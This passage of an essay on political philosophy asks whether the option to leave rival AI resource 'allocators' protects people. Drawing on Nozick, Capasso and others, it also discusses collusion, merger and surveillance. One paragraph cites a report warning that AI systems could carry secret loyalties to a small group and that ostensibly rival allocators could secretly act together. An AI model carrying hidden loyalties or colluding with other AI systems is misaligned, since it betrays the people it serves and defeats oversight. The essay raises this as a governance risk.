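Rival allocators might also collude. If A and B agreed that both would deliver 5, each would keep 5,000 and nobody would gain by moving. Nozick excluded such agreements by letting people imagine another competitor, but a new competitor to A would need farms and power stations. About 140 governments have tried something comparable by endorsing a plan for a 15 percent minimum tax on multinational companies. Somin opposes the plan because it would suppress competition between countries. Supporters want it for the same reason, since such competition drains the budgets that pay for public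 services. Somin expects many of these governments not to pass the necessary laws, so agreements among many competitors can be fragile. Two AI systems that could inspect each other's accounts might keep one much more easily.

Two competing allocators might merge, perhaps with everyone's approval. Keeping two sets of warehouses wastes resources, and people who had never had to use their second provider could well vote to save the expense. One might also conquer the other, since a rival strong enough to protect refugees is probably strong enough to fight. War has sometimes been the only way to free people, as when the Allied armies ended Hitler's rule, but with enormous loss of life. A mutual ban on war, like the one in Alexander's archipelago, needs an enforcer, and that enforcer would have no rival.

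Finally, one owner might have controlled both allocators from the start. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that developers could build AI systems with secret loyalties to a small group. Two allocators that ran on models from one developer could appear independent for years and then act together. Keeping rival allocators independent would mean checking who trained them and who could change them, as well as who owned their power stations.

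Competition can also work against people. Kulveit and colleagues expect organizations that keep relying on people to lose out to those that don't. In the example, A starts with more left over than B because it gives people less, and it could use the surplus to expand. B ends up with more if people can move and take their claims with them, but otherwise A wins.

### When every provider plays by the same rules

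In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, the philosopher Marianna Capasso (2025) doubts that choosing between providers brings freedom. Capasso draws on neo-republican philosophy, which holds that people are unfree whenever somebody has uncontrolled power over them, even if that power is never used, as with a slave whose master is kind. Most defenders of exit in this tradition argue that workers who can easily quit aren't under an employer's uncontrolled power.

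Capasso replies that domination can be structural, meaning it comes from rules and habits that many employers share. Job applicants with non-Western names sometimes alter their profiles to get past automated screening. Turning down one employer doesn't help them much if the next uses similar software. Workers can then choose between employers, but employers still set the rules. Capasso makes a related criticism of universal basic income, which may help people quit but doesn't change the power structures they work under.

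Voice has trouble changing such structures too. In 2020, after unions sued the delivery company Deliveroo, a court in Bologna found that its scoring system, Frank, had treated riders who missed shifts because of a strike or illness the same as those who missed them for trivial reasons. Their lower scores could reduce their future work. The court ordered Deliveroo to compensate the unions, but the algorithm stayed the same. Capasso concludes that workers need to take part in writing the rules beforehand, through what she calls workplace democracy.

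Capasso writes about companies that use AI to manage workers. A population that does no work would be in a weaker position than riders, who can strike and whose employer was subject to a court. The argument still applies to rival allocators. If both learned from the same data that people who complain are troublesome, a critic who left one could be treated as troublesome by the other. Capasso's objection works best against the claim that exit is enough. Exit still helps, since a rider who can change companies is safer than one who can't, and the second allocator might have learned something different.

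### The case against exit

Some of the strongest objections to exit are that it can harm those who stay, or everyone. The kibbutzim had trouble keeping equal pay once their most productive members could do better elsewhere. Nozick's framework has the same weakness by design, because a community can share equally only while every member agrees. Transferable claims would bring this problem into an automated economy. Sick people need more than 10 units a year, and an allocator that charged healthy people to cover them would lose its healthy members to one that didn't.

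Alexander describes a similar problem, in which families might move to an island with excellent schools and high taxes, then leave as soon as their children graduate. He suggests making such people pay higher taxes after they move, perhaps to UniGov if they fled oppression. A rule that every allocator must contribute to the care of the sick would serve the same purpose. But people could not influence the decisions covered by such a rule by switching allocators, so they would need a vote or a court.

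Another objection is that exit makes possible communities that some of their members can't leave. Kukathas accepts that his archipelago would have room for communities that practice female genital mutilation, and that it would leave children at the mercy of their groups. He thinks it more dangerous to let a state decide what is right for everyone. Alexander has UniGov enforce strict laws on raising children. Small children can't use a right to leave, so someone outside the community has to be able to enter it. An AI allocator might be good at noticing that a child has stopped going to school or has unexplained injuries, but it would have to watch every family, including those that had left to avoid the allocator.

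If one group anywhere could make a virus that kills billions of people, an island that nobody inspects could threaten the whole world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that comprehensive surveillance and global governance would protect against many such dangers. An Effective Altruism Forum comment on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of Bostrom, quotes him as saying that the strength of this argument depends on how likely it is that such technologies exist, and notes that he also discusses the downsides of surveillance. As Caplan warns, people who turn to world government to prevent a catastrophe may bring about a tyranny that lasts for centuries.

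Somin thinks agreements between a few major powers can handle most shared problems, and he cites the 1987 Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Such agreements may work less well for a virus. A pollution agreement can survive some cheating, but a single violation involving a lethal pathogen might be enough to cause a disaster.

The danger is a reason to inspect everyone, but it doesn't require one body to feed everyone. Inspectors could search laboratories on every island without controlling anybody's food, just as each of Frey and Eichenberger's jurisdictions performs one function. People could then leave an allocator without escaping inspection. But the inspectors would need enough force to enter any community that refused them, and they could use that force to take over its food supply, so the arrangement would work only as well as the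 limits on their power.
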